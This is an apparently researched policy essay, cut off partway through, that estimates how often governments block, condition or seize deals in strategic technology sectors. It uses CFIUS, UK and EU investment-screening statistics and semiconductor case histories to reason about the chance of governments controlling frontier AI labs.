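# How often governments intervene in strategic technology companies, and what that implies for government control of AI labs

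## What counts as government control of an AI lab, and what is a base rate?

Governments can intervene in several ways in companies whose technology they consider important to national security. They can review a sale to a foreign buyer, attach conditions to it, block it or undo it. They can also take shares or veto rights in a company, or order it to do something or stop doing it. They occasionally take a company over. Most of these interventions have happened often enough in semiconductors and telecommunications to count. The record in artificial intelligence is only a few years long, so any estimate of how likely a government is to take control of a leading AI company depends on older cases from other industries. Using them means deciding what "control" means and which cases are similar enough.

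Frontier AI developers, usually called AI labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and China has a competing group of mostly private firms. Governments care about them because a model that drafts emails may also be able to find security holes in software, help plan military operations or make it easier to build a biological weapon. Anthropic, for example, at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations because of its cyberattack capabilities, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Frontier AI also worries states that have no lab of their own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and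 cyber security, treats it as a strategic asset that a lab's home government can control and that other countries only depend on.

### The range of interventions

From weak to strong, the interventions run roughly as follows.

1. Review. Officials examine a deal, usually a foreign purchase, and can demand information about it. They decide only whether to clear it or go further. In the United States the reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies.
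2. Mitigation. Officials let the deal proceed on conditions, for instance about who may handle sensitive data. The state decides some of the terms on which the company operates afterwards.
3. A blocked deal. The government forbids the purchase, and so decides who may not own the company.
4. Forced divestment. The government orders an owner to sell a company or stake that it already holds. The state decides that this owner must go, and sometimes has a say in who comes next.
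5. A golden share or equity stake. A golden share is a share or right that lets a government veto certain company decisions, however small its economic stake. The state decides whatever the veto covers. An ordinary stake brings votes in proportion to its size, or no votes at all if the terms exclude them.
6. Direction of conduct. The government issues a binding order about what the company may build, sell or do, and the owners stay the same; the 2026 restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model is an example. On that one matter the state decides in place of the management.
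7. Seizure. The state takes over the company's management or ownership without its consent, and can then decide anything the managers or owners could.

The order is approximate. A stake without votes gives a government less say than a strict mitigation agreement does, and an order to withdraw a company's main product can do more damage than a golden share that the government never uses. Review, mitigation, blocking and divestment all require a transaction or an existing holding, almost always involving a foreign party, so a lab that raises its money at home may never face them. A government can take a stake, issue an order or seize a company even when nobody is selling.

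### Ownership, control and nationalization

Ownership is a claim on a company's assets and profits, and control is the power to make its decisions. A party often has one without the other. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the US federal regulation that CFIUS applies, defines control as the power, "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised", to decide important matters affecting a company. The power may come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or some other arrangement. The important matters include selling the main assets, closing or moving research facilities, ending significant contracts, choosing new lines of business, and appointing senior managers or staff with access to sensitive technology.

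The regulation's worked examples show how little the percentages settle:

- An investor with 7 percent of the votes and the right to terminate significant contracts has control.
- So does an investor with 9 percent and certain vetoes, including one over the dismissal of senior executives.
- An investor with 13 percent, one seat on a board of seven and only standard protections for minority shareholders does not.
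- Neither does an investor with 20 percent who has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive.
- In a partnership where two limited partners hold 49 percent each, the general partner with the remaining 2 percent and sole authority over decisions controls it alone.

These rules cover foreign investors in American companies, not the US government's own holdings, but they are still a good test of whether those holdings amount to control. The words "whether or not exercised" matter most for golden shares. Under this test, a government has control from the day it obtains a sufficiently broad veto, so counting only the vetoes it casts would miss most of the control these shares give it.

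The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, draws a similar line in its guidelines on state-owned enterprises. Whether a golden share amounts to control depends on the powers that come with it. The OECD also makes two exclusions that affect any count of government control. Influence through genuine regulation is normally not control, however much it constrains a company. Companies that a state holds for a limited, well-defined period after a bankruptcy or similar failure normally do not count as state-owned, although most people would call some of those rescues takeovers.

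A 2012 paper by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, reserves "nationalization" for takings across a whole industry or economy and uses "expropriation" for the taking of a particular enterprise or property. By that definition, a government that took over only OpenAI would be expropriating it. Few people in the AI debate observe this distinction. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applies "nationalization" to government ownership stakes in AI companies, while Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) uses it for outright confiscation with a token payment to the owners. Ownership stakes and confiscation differ enormously in legality and likelihood. UNCTAD lists four conditions for a lawful taking under international law (a public purpose, no discrimination, due process and compensation), and Ackerman's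 version would not meet the compensation condition.

Here nationalization means that the state brings a private company, or a whole industry, into public ownership. Not every nationalization is a seizure, because shareholders may welcome a buyout. A seizure can also happen without nationalization, as when the state temporarily takes over management against the company's will but the shares never change hands.

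Soft nationalization means state control of a private company through contracts, rules, stakes or pressure, without full ownership. The Cairo Review treats the subject as a continuum with formal seizure at the far end, and says the real dispute is over who holds the models, who may use them and who decides on their release. It expects Washington to escalate in stages, first gaining visibility through reporting and testing, then a say over certain releases, and then integrating labs into classified and defense work. The government would consider outright nationalization only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The article says soft nationalization is already underway in the United States.

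Whether a government power over an AI lab counts as control depends on where the threshold sits. A reporting duty gives officials information about a lab but no power over its decisions, so it is not control under the CFIUS or OECD test. A power to hold back a finished model is much closer to control because it lets the government decide what the company may sell. Even then the label is contestable, because a government can present such a power as ordinary safety regulation. UNCTAD's category of indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the title but loses all or nearly all of the investment's value or use, is at the far end of the scale. A temporary restriction on one model falls well short of that.

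One argument is that governments will mostly stop short of ownership because they do not need it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares AI with nuclear technology and concludes that states want to control a technology's strategic uses and do not need to own the underlying science. The comparison is weak in one respect, since the US government built the first nuclear weapons itself and later let private firms in under license, whereas private firms built frontier AI. But the distinction between control of uses and ownership still holds, and China gives it some support. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can already steer its labs through licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less reason to seize them. A count of formal takeovers would therefore understate state control in China, perhaps badly.

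### Base rates and denominators

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, used as the starting point of a forecast. The set, called the reference class, contains the cases a forecaster judges similar enough to the question at hand. The denominator is the number of cases in which the outcome could have happened, whether or not it did. It is easy to overlook because a government that blocks a chip merger makes headlines, while the hundreds of deals that go through in the same year do not. A list of famous interventions is therefore not enough to calculate a base rate, because it leaves out the denominator.

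The base rate depends heavily on which deals are counted. Suppose that over ten years foreigners agree to buy 10,000 technology companies in some country. The screening office reviews 500 of these deals, and in 40 of those the buyer has ties to a hostile state. The government blocks ten deals, all of them among the 40. It has then blocked 0.1% of all the deals, 2% of the reviewed deals, and 25% of the deals in which the buyer has ties to a hostile state.

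| Denominator | Deals | Blocked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All foreign purchases | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Reviewed purchases | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Reviewed purchases with a hostile-state buyer | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The same ten cases yield three rates that differ by up to a factor of 250, and none is wrong. An investor from a friendly country considering an ordinary acquisition would want a rate close to the one in the top row, and should probably use an even lower one. A lawyer advising a state-linked buyer from the hostile country needs the rate in the bottom row.

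The numerator can change too. Suppose the buyers in another 12 of the 40 deals gave up after officials objected, before anyone issued a formal order. If we count those deals as stopped by the government, the rate for hostile-state buyers is 22 in 40, or 55 percent. The rate also depends on whether we count reviews or purchases. If companies withdrew and refiled some deals, the 500 reviews might cover only 450 purchases.

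Governments can issue orders or seize companies without a deal, so the natural denominator for these actions is company-years. For example, one seizure among 100 strategic companies observed over 20 years is a rate of one in 2,000 company-years, or 0.05 percent per company per year. If the seized company was one of only ten that had ever openly defied the government, the same seizure also gives a rate of one in ten among defiant companies.

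Forecasters start from base rates because the details of a vivid case tend to pull estimates too far. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. In its simplest form, it is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) across many questions, so lower is better. If a kind of event happens 2 percent of the time, a forecaster who always says 2 percent will average about 0.02. One who finds each case alarming and always says 30 percent will average about 0.10, five times worse, despite looking prescient on the rare occasions when the event occurs.

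The experimental evidence for starting with a base rate is positive but less clear than the method's reputation suggests. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, studied a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over an untrained control group. The training also covered other techniques, such as averaging independent estimates, so the gain can't be credited to base rates alone. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, came closer to isolating the effect, but they tested language models rather than people. They told four models from 2024 to begin with the historical frequency of similar events and adjust from there. The average Brier score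 improved by 0.011, on scores of a little over 0.2, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those models are far behind current ones, and the result is weak evidence about people. The arithmetic in the previous paragraph is probably a better reason to begin with a base rate, at least for rare events.

### One event, many reference classes

Every event belongs to many classes at once, and the classes have different rates. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate it with a version of an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people in the crowd, only 10 paid. Ten of the crowd are boy scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is in the crowd, and he is both a scout and a Canadian. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if he counts as a member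 of the crowd, 10 percent if he counts as a scout and 33 percent if he counts as a Canadian. (The totals happen to give Alfred away: nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, so with only ten payers somebody must be both, and he is the only candidate. With a few more payers in the crowd the puzzle comes back.)

The traditional advice is to use the most specific class with reliable data. In Alfred's case the most specific class is Canadian scouts, and he is its only member. Broader classes have enough cases to yield a stable rate, but their members resemble him less and less.

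An AI lab is in the same position as Alfred. Suppose we want to estimate the chance that the US government will seize Anthropic within five years. Anthropic is a large American company, and the government almost never seizes those. But it also supplies technology with military uses, sells a product the government has already restricted, and has quarreled with the Pentagon over what its models may do. Each description gives a different set of precedents with a different rate. Only Anthropic fits all of them, and the five years have not passed, so the combined description has no past outcomes from which to calculate a rate.

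Having many cases eases the problem in some fields. Roth and Tolbert show that when two statistical models make predictions about thousands of people and often disagree, the outcomes in the cases where they disagree can be used to show that at least one model is wrong and to improve it. A life insurer can do this every year, but nobody can do it for a handful of AI labs and an outcome that has not yet occurred. Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that the problem remains for a single case.

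A forecaster can calculate the rate in several defensible classes and compare the results. If the rates are close together, the choice of class hardly matters. If they range from a fraction of a percent to 25%, as in the invented screening example, two people who disagree about the forecast may be disagreeing about which precedents are relevant, and they can argue about that directly. Naming the classes before counting anything also helps, because someone who already has an answer in mind can usually find a class that supports it.

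## How often do national-security reviews block a deal?

Between 2016 and 2025, the U.S. government stopped about 6 percent of the foreign purchases that went through a full filing with CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments. This estimate, based on CFIUS's published figures, includes buyers who gave up after CFIUS objected. Presidential prohibitions, which are orders by the President that block or unwind a foreign investment after a CFIUS review, are much rarer. Companies filed 2,263 notices in that period, and presidents issued nine such orders on them, a rate of 0.4 percent. That rate is misleading because it leaves out the much larger group of buyers who gave up and counts many deals more than once.

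### How CFIUS handles a filing

Most filings are voluntary. The law requires a filing for certain investments in companies that make critical technologies, and for some deals in which a foreign government has a substantial interest in the buyer. Other buyers file to get a "safe harbor," which means CFIUS and the President will not review a cleared deal again unless, for example, the parties misstated something material. An unfiled deal stays open to review indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026).

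The parties can start by filing either a short declaration or a full notice. CFIUS has 30 days to assess a declaration. It can then clear the deal, ask for a full notice, tell the parties that it cannot decide on the declaration alone, or open a review on its own authority. The 140 declarations in CFIUS's annual report for 2025 ended in 92 clearances, 36 requests for a notice, 11 cases that CFIUS could not decide on the declaration alone, and one withdrawal.

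A notice is the full filing. The parties send a draft, CFIUS comments on it, and a 45-day review begins once the committee accepts the final version. The Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat, and the agencies weigh it together with the vulnerabilities of the American business and the consequences for national security.

CFIUS investigates a deal for up to 45 more days if it finds an unresolved risk. It normally also investigates if a foreign government controls the buyer, or if the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control. CFIUS can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances, and did so eight times in 2025.

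By this stage officials have usually told the parties about any concerns. The parties can accept mitigation, abandon the deal, or withdraw the notice and file it again, which restarts the review period and gives both sides more time to negotiate.

If they do none of these and the risk remains, CFIUS can refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide. To block a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the buyer might act in a way that threatens national security, and must conclude that no other law gives adequate power to deal with the risk. The President must announce the decision publicly, but CFIUS must keep almost everything the parties tell it confidential, including the fact that they filed. Prohibitions are therefore the only outcome the public reliably hears about.

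The statutory periods for a single notice add up to at most 120 days (45, 45, 15 and 15). Refiling can make the process much longer, and so can a government shutdown, because the periods are paused when funding lapses.

### From 0.4 percent to 6 percent

Of the 2,263 notices filed from 2016 to 2025, CFIUS took 1,261 to investigation. The parties withdrew 555 notices: 19 during the review and 536 after the investigation began. Withdrawals outnumbered presidential decisions by about sixty to one, so any useful estimate of how often reviews block deals depends on what happened to the withdrawn deals.

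In 2025, companies filed 207 notices and withdrew 61. They refiled 51 of those, 37 that year and 14 in 2026, and abandoned the other 10 deals. Because a refiled deal has more than one notice, we count each deal only by its last one. Subtracting the 51 notices that companies later refiled leaves 156 deals whose last notice was filed in 2025.

The President prohibited two of them. That is 1.0 percent of notices but 1.3 percent of deals, a small correction. The numerator changes far more. In seven of the ten abandoned deals, the parties gave up either because CFIUS could find no conditions that would remove the risk or because they refused the conditions it proposed. The other three buyers left for commercial reasons. Adding the seven to the two prohibitions gives nine stopped deals out of 156, or 5.8 percent. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026) reaches the same nine but divides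 by all 207 notices, which gives 4.3 percent, and warns that refiling makes the true rate higher. The remaining 144 or so deals went ahead, 15 of them with a mitigation agreement. (CFIUS also rejected three notices that year, so the number cleared may be slightly lower.)

The same method works for the whole decade.

| Year | Notices | Withdrawn | Refiled | Deals that ended | Abandoned over security concerns | Prohibited | Share stopped |
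|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 27 | 15 | 157 | 3 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 2017 | 237 | 74 | 44 | 193 | 24 | 1 | 13.0% |
| 2018 | 229 | 66 | 42 | 187 | 18 | 1 | 10.2% |
| 2019 | 231 | 30 | 18 | 213 | 8 | 1 | 4.2% |
| 2020 | 187 | 29 | 21 | 166 | 7 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 2021 | 272 | 74 | about 63 | 209 | 9 | 0 | 4.3% |
| 2022 | 286 | 88 | 68 | 218 | 12 | 0 | 5.5% |
| 2023 | 233 | 57 | 43 | 190 | 9 | 0 | 4.7% |
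| 2024 | 209 | 49 | 42 | 167 | 4 | 2 | 3.6% |
| 2025 | 207 | 61 | 51 | 156 | 7 | 2 | 5.8% |
| Total | 2,263 | 555 | about 407 | 1,856 | 101 | 9 | 5.9% |

Each prohibition is counted in the year its review began, which is sometimes a year before the order. The figures for refilings and abandonments come from CFIUS's *Notices, Withdrawals, and Presidential Decisions for Covered Transactions* for 2016 to 2019 and from the committee's annual reports for 2024 and 2025. Those for 2020 to 2023 come from law firms' summaries. The abandonments for 2020 to 2022 are from JD Supra's *Treasury's 2022 CFIUS Annual Report*, and both figures for 2023 are from Morrison Foerster's *Key Points from the 2023 CFIUS Annual Report*. The refilings are from *CFIUS Releases 2020 Annual Report* for 2020 and from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Annual Report Highlights U.S. Efforts to Oversee Foreign Investment Transactions*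 for 2022. The 2021 refilings are an estimate, because they were 23 percent of that year's notices according to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department releases 2023 CFIUS annual report* (2024).

These percentages are probably a little low. Davis Polk used CFIUS's published share of "distinct" notices to infer that there were only about 167 separate deals in 2023, rather than 190. It calculated rates of 5.4 percent for 2023 and 6.7 percent for 2022. Either way, the rate is about one deal in 17.

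An abandoned deal may or may not count as blocked, depending on why the parties gave up. If CFIUS told them that no conditions would be enough and that it was ready to go to the President, the government effectively blocked the deal. If they rejected conditions that CFIUS had offered, the government was willing to allow the purchase, though perhaps on terms that defeated its purpose. CFIUS combines the two groups, so the rate of true refusals lies somewhere between 0.5 percent (prohibitions alone, per deal) and 5.9 percent. The figures also understate the effect of reviews. Some buyers who cite commercial reasons may have given up because of the delay, and nobody counts the purchases that buyers never attempted because they expected a refusal.

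The rate is lower if the total includes the many deals that clear on a declaration and never need a notice. Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) removes the double counting across both forms and estimates about 274 separate deals in 2025, of which the nine stopped deals are 3.3 percent. Linklaters' *Slowing Down in More Ways than One* estimates 321 deals for 2022, and Mondaq's *CFIUS Trends, Tactics and Transformations from the 2024 Annual Report* gives 277 for 2024, for rates of 3.7 and 2.2 percent. These totals exclude foreign investments that nobody files. CFIUS identified thousands of candidates in 2025, looked into 90, opened formal inquiries into 62 and ended up with 11 filings.

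Presidents signed nine orders while buyers abandoned 101 deals, so a count of signed orders alone would miss eleven out of every twelve deals that the government stopped. This ratio may be the most useful number here for a forecast about AI labs, because the same undercount is likely wherever a government can get its way by threatening an order. A count of interventions in AI companies should therefore include threats as well as orders.

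### The eleven prohibitions

Presidents have prohibited eleven foreign investments in total, on the Congressional Research Service's count as of April 2026.

| Year of order | US business | Buyer | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | MAMCO | CATIC | Aerospace |
| 2012 | Four wind farms | Ralls (Sany Group) | Renewable energy |
| 2016 | Aixtron | Grand Chip | Semiconductors |
| 2017 | Lattice | Canyon Bridge | Semiconductors |
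| 2018 | Qualcomm | Broadcom | Semiconductors |
| 2020 | StayNTouch | Shiji | Software |
| 2020 | Musical.ly* | ByteDance | Digital platform |
| 2024 | Real estate | MineOne | Cryptocurrency mining |
| 2025 | U.S. Steel* | Nippon Steel | Steel |
| 2025 | Jupiter Systems | Suirui | Audiovisual equipment |
| 2026 | EMCORE | HieFo | Semiconductors |

\* The government ultimately did not enforce the order.

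Congress wrote the President's blocking power into law in 1988. There were two orders in the 27 years before 2016 and nine in the ten years and four months after, which is roughly twelve times as many per year. Few companies have ever received one, though, and the orders come in clumps. No notice filed in 2021, 2022 or 2023 led to a prohibition, and four from the next two years did. (Morgan Lewis identifies U.S. Steel as one of the two decisions for 2025. That notice dates from 2024, and the two for 2025 are Jupiter Systems and EMCORE.)

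Nine of the eleven buyers were Chinese or had Chinese owners or backers, so the average rate is a poor guide to any particular buyer's chances of being blocked. The exceptions were Broadcom, then based in Singapore, and Japan's Nippon Steel. From 2023 to 2025, Chinese investors accounted for 92 of 649 notices. Four notices from those years led to prohibitions, three of them against buyers with Chinese ties. That is a rate of about 3.3 percent for Chinese investors, compared with 0.2 percent, or one in 557 notices, for everyone else. The ratio between those rates is very uncertain, because there were only four prohibitions and CFIUS may have recorded one of the three buyers under another country. But the gap is probably wider per deal than per notice, because CFIUS's figures show that Chinese buyers refile more often. In 2025 they filed the most notices, 33, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates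 and Canada each accounted for more separate deals.

Abandoned deals fit this pattern less closely. Covington's *CFIUS Annual Report Shows Transactions Facing Longer Road to Approval* (2023) noted that most failed deals in earlier years had involved Chinese buyers, but that more deals with buyers from other countries seemed to be failing in 2022. Covington could not tell whether CFIUS had become more opposed to those deals or had only begun to ask for conditions the buyers would not accept.

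### Deals that clear on conditions

The government more often approves a deal with conditions than blocks it. Commentators quote two different shares for this, which differ only because they are based on different definitions.

The narrower count covers deals that CFIUS cleared after signing a mitigation agreement or, rarely, imposing an order. There were 15 in 2025, or 7 percent of notices. The broader count covers every notice on which CFIUS adopted any measure, and there were 25, or 12 percent. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) breaks down the other ten. Two were agreements covering risks that remained after the parties had abandoned the deal, five were conditions attached to other abandonments, and three were interim protections while CFIUS was still deciding. Because these extra measures mostly limit risk until a deal is abandoned or decided, the narrower count better shows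 how often a company goes on operating under the government's terms.

| Year | Cleared with mitigation | Any measure or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10% | 11% |
| 2022 | 14% | 18% |
| 2023 | 15% | 18% |
| 2024 | 8% | 12% |
| 2025 | 7% | 12% |

Both measures fell sharply in 2024. Part of the fall in the broader measure is a return to normal, since Akin's *CFIUS Reports Substantial Increase in Use of Mitigation Measures in 2022* (2023) recorded a jump from 31 cases to 52 in a single year. Covington puts the narrower share at 9 to 13 percent for 2016 to 2020, which makes 2022 and 2023 unusually high and 2024 and 2025 somewhat low. Dechert points out that the decline began before the Trump administration took office, so the administration's February 2025 investment policy, which aims to end open-ended mitigation agreements, did not start it.

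Some of the conditions give the government a say in how a company is managed. CFIUS lists agreements that require a government-approved security officer or board member, restrict who may hold certain jobs, keep facilities in the United States, or oblige a company to consult officials before certain business decisions. At the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, down from 242 a year earlier. The total is more than ten times the fifteen new agreements made in a year. These arrangements are the closest thing in the CFIUS record to the soft control that people predict for AI labs.

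### Stricter officials or a wider law?

Filings and prohibitions have both risen since the early 2010s. Officials may have become more willing to intervene, or the law may just bring more deals to them. In 2018, Congress extended CFIUS's jurisdiction to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to real estate near military bases and ports. The main rules took effect in February 2020.

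The biggest jump came in 2017, when the share of deals that the government stopped rose from 2.5 to 13 percent. CFIUS's report on 2016 and 2017 shows that the old law still applied, which counts against jurisdiction as the explanation. Notices rose 38 percent that year, while the number of foreign acquisitions in the United States rose about 10 percent, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *CFIUS data*. Norton Rose Fulbright's *CFIUS 2020 data* reports a similar break between administrations, with parties withdrawing 8.9 percent of filings under Obama and 21.7 percent in Trump's first term. A surge of bids from sensitive buyers could have raised the share of deals stopped even if officials applied the same standard, but it would need to have been very large to produce a fivefold increase in one year.

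Filings grew after the wider law took effect, with notices peaking at 286 in 2022 and total filings, including declarations, peaking at 440. The share of deals the government stopped did not grow, staying between 4 and 6 percent in nearly every year from 2019 on. This is roughly what we would expect from a wider law if the new filings were mostly harmless. Real estate, which the wider law added, accounted for only 14 of 347 filings in 2025.

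CFIUS's wider jurisdiction also explains little of the rise in presidential orders. Of the nine orders since 2016, only the MineOne order, which concerned land, clearly depended on the 2018 law. The other eight concerned purchases of a company or its assets, which the earlier law already covered. The 2018 law also told CFIUS to look for deals that nobody had filed, and this harder searching may have contributed more to the rise. Dechert notes that both buyers that received orders on 2025 notices had already completed their purchases. An owner who has to sell a business probably has more reason to hold out for a presidential decision than a bidder who can walk away. CFIUS's inquiries into unfiled deals fell from 135 in 2021 to 62 in 2025.

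The share of notices that go to investigation is a popular indicator, but it should not be used to judge how strict reviews are. It fell from 69 to 49 percent between 2018 and 2019. Bloomberg Government's *CFIUS Data Show Fewer Deals Investigated, Abandoned* reports the Treasury's explanation that the 2018 law lengthened the initial review from 30 to 45 days, which let officials finish more cases without an investigation.

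The broadest measure of how often CFIUS intervenes combines the deals it stopped with those it cleared with mitigation. Together these made up 24 percent of the deals that ended in 2022, 23 percent in 2023, 13 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025. Presidential orders therefore became more frequent while intervention overall became rarer. The evidence fits a one-time rise in willingness to intervene around 2017, which has partly reversed, better than the steady climb that the list of prohibitions alone would suggest.

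Clifford Chance suggests that the small increase in stopped deals in 2025 may reflect more sensitive filings, because notices involving semiconductor and aerospace manufacturers rose sharply that year. But abandonments rose only from four to seven, so random variation is an equally good explanation.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's National Security and Investment Act of 2021 requires filings for acquisitions in 17 sensitive sectors, including artificial intelligence, and applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. Officials clear most filings after a short screening and "call in" the rest for a full assessment. The government can then issue a final order that attaches conditions or blocks the deal.

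According to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26*, UK officials received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026 and called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. The government issued nine final orders, down from 17 a year earlier. Eight imposed conditions and one blocked the deal. The block rate was therefore 0.08 percent of notifications, or 1.7 percent of called-in deals, and officials intervened in 15 percent of called-in deals. Like the American count of presidential orders, these figures for interventions exclude deals that the parties dropped during the assessment.

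Clifford Chance reports that 0.4 percent of deals notified in Britain ended in a final order. The uncorrected American rate of presidential prohibitions is the same only by coincidence. Most of the British orders imposed conditions rather than blocking the deal, and the British notifications include many domestic deals and internal reorganizations that an American buyer would never take to CFIUS.

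Buyers with British links accounted for 72 percent of accepted notifications and five of the nine orders. Chinese links appeared in about 18 of the 60 called-in deals (30 percent) and in three of the orders. Called-in deals with Chinese links seem to have been about as likely to end in an order (one in six) as called-in deals overall (one in seven), though three orders are too few to be sure. If Chinese buyers face a higher hurdle in Britain, it is more likely to be at the call-in stage. The act also covers domestic buyers, which makes it a closer precedent than CFIUS for a lab with no foreign investors, although officials still cannot act without an acquisition. Officials called in at least one deal in every sector except synthetic biology, so at least one of the 60 involved artificial intelligence.

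In the European Union, each member state decides whether to block purchases in its own territory, and the European Commission can only give an opinion. Member states handled 1,808 cases in 2023, according to the Commission's annual report, and formally screened a little over half of them. Of the cases they decided, they cleared 85 percent without conditions and 10 percent with conditions, and blocked 1 percent. The parties withdrew the remaining 4 percent. This is close to the American pattern in 2025, when the President prohibited 1.3 percent of the deals whose reviews ended and CFIUS cleared 10 percent with mitigation. The European withdrawals raise the same problem as the American ones, since some buyers presumably gave up because officials objected.

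Block rates are hard to compare across countries because each country reviews a different range of deals. Japan requires advance filing for stakes as small as 1 percent in listed companies in sensitive sectors, with exemptions for some investors, and Australia's foreign investment rules extend to residential property. A low block rate in either country would be weak evidence of how strict its officials are with a chip company or an AI lab.

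China also reviews foreign investments for security risks, but it doesn't publish comparable statistics. Outsiders learn of a review when officials announce a decision or a company discloses one. These known cases can show what the government is willing to do, but not what share of deals it blocks, because nobody outside the government knows how many it has examined and let through.

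## What happened to deals in semiconductors and telecoms?

Four of the eleven foreign investments that US presidents have prohibited involved chip businesses, and in three of the four the buyer had Chinese owners or backers. None of the eleven involved a telephone or internet carrier, but the government can refuse or revoke the licenses that carriers need. In both industries the buyer's ties to a rival state matter much more than the size of the deal. Among notices filed from 2023 to 2025 for purchases of American manufacturers, presidents prohibited about one in ten from Chinese buyers, compared with about one in 200 from other buyers. The US telecoms regulator refused or revoked the licenses of all five Chinese state-owned carriers that it ruled on between 2019 and 2022.

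### Chip deals with Chinese buyers

| Target | Buyer | Price | Order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aixtron | Grand Chip (China) | about €670 million | December 2, 2016 | Offer lapsed |
| Lattice | Canyon Bridge (Chinese state money) | $1.3 billion | September 13, 2017 | Deal ended the same day |
| Qualcomm | Broadcom (Singapore) | $117 billion | March 12, 2018 | Offer withdrawn two days later |
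| EMCORE's chip business | HieFo (controlled by a Chinese citizen) | $2.92 million | January 2, 2026 | HieFo sold to Semtech in March 2026 |

The largest of these deals was worth 40,000 times as much as the smallest, so a low price is no protection.

Aixtron, a German company, makes machines that chipmakers use to deposit thin layers of material on wafers. Germany's economics ministry cleared a takeover offer from Grand Chip, a Chinese-owned bidder, on September 8, 2016. Semiconductor Today (2016) reported that the ministry withdrew the clearance on October 21 because a sale could reveal know-how with defense uses. CFIUS could review the deal because Aixtron's American business accounted for about a fifth of its staff and sales. The committee told the companies it would refer the case to the President unless they gave up the deal. They refused, according to Newswire.ca's *Voluntary public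 takeover offer by Grand Chip Investment GmbH for AIXTRON SE* (2016), and President Obama blocked the purchase on the last day the law allowed. The Treasury's explanation, quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *President Obama blocks proposed Chinese acquisition of controlling interest*, cited the military applications of Aixtron's technical knowledge and the American business's contribution to that knowledge. Obama's order covered only the American business (National Law Review 2016), but Grand Chip let the whole offer lapse within a week.

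On September 13, 2017, President Trump blocked the sale of Lattice, which makes chips that customers can reprogram after manufacture. Simpson Thacher's *President Trump Blocks Sale of Lattice Semiconductor to Private Equity Fund* (2017) describes the buyer as a firm managed by US nationals and funded by several Chinese state-owned entities. The companies filed with CFIUS in December 2016, then withdrew and refiled twice, so this one deal produced three notices, according to Akin Gump's *International Trade Alert* (2017). Lattice disclosed on September 1 that CFIUS would recommend a prohibition. WorldECR's *President Trump stymies Chinese bid for US chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor* (2017) lists the stated risks: the transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role, the integrity of the chip supply chain and the US government's own use of Lattice products. Lattice Semiconductor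 (2017) said that the parties and CFIUS had failed to agree on mitigation.

The EMCORE deal differs from the other three because it had closed long before the order. HieFo, which began as a management buyout, took over EMCORE's digital chips business and indium phosphide wafer factory in April 2024. (Bloomberg Law's *Trump Blocks HieFo Chip Deal With Emcore, Citing Security* (2026) gives the price.) According to the US Treasury's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*, HieFo filed with CFIUS only after the committee's team for unfiled deals had investigated. The Treasury cited the risks that HieFo could gain access to EMCORE's know-how and could divert the supply of chips away from the United States.

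Trump gave HieFo 180 days to sell the assets it had bought from EMCORE. HieFo was a Delaware company, but the White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* bases the order on the fact that a Chinese citizen controlled HieFo. Two months later Semtech (2026), an American chip company, announced that it had bought HieFo for about $34 million, and CFIUS did not object. The price was nearly twelve times what HieFo had paid, although HieFo had run the business for almost two years by then and demand from AI data centers was growing quickly.

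Britain also undid a completed chip deal. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, took full ownership of Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales in July 2021. Ministers did not intervene at first, but the National Security and Investment Act, which came into force in January 2022, let them review deals completed since November 2020. They called this one in for review in May 2022 and that November ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of the fab. They said Nexperia might bring back compound semiconductor work at the site in a way that undermined British capabilities, and that the site might give it access to expertise in the surrounding cluster of chip firms. Ministers also attached conditions to the purchase by the replacement buyer, a subsidiary of the American company Vishay, which a later entry in the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment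 Act 2021* (2022) covers.

### Chip deals that ended without an order

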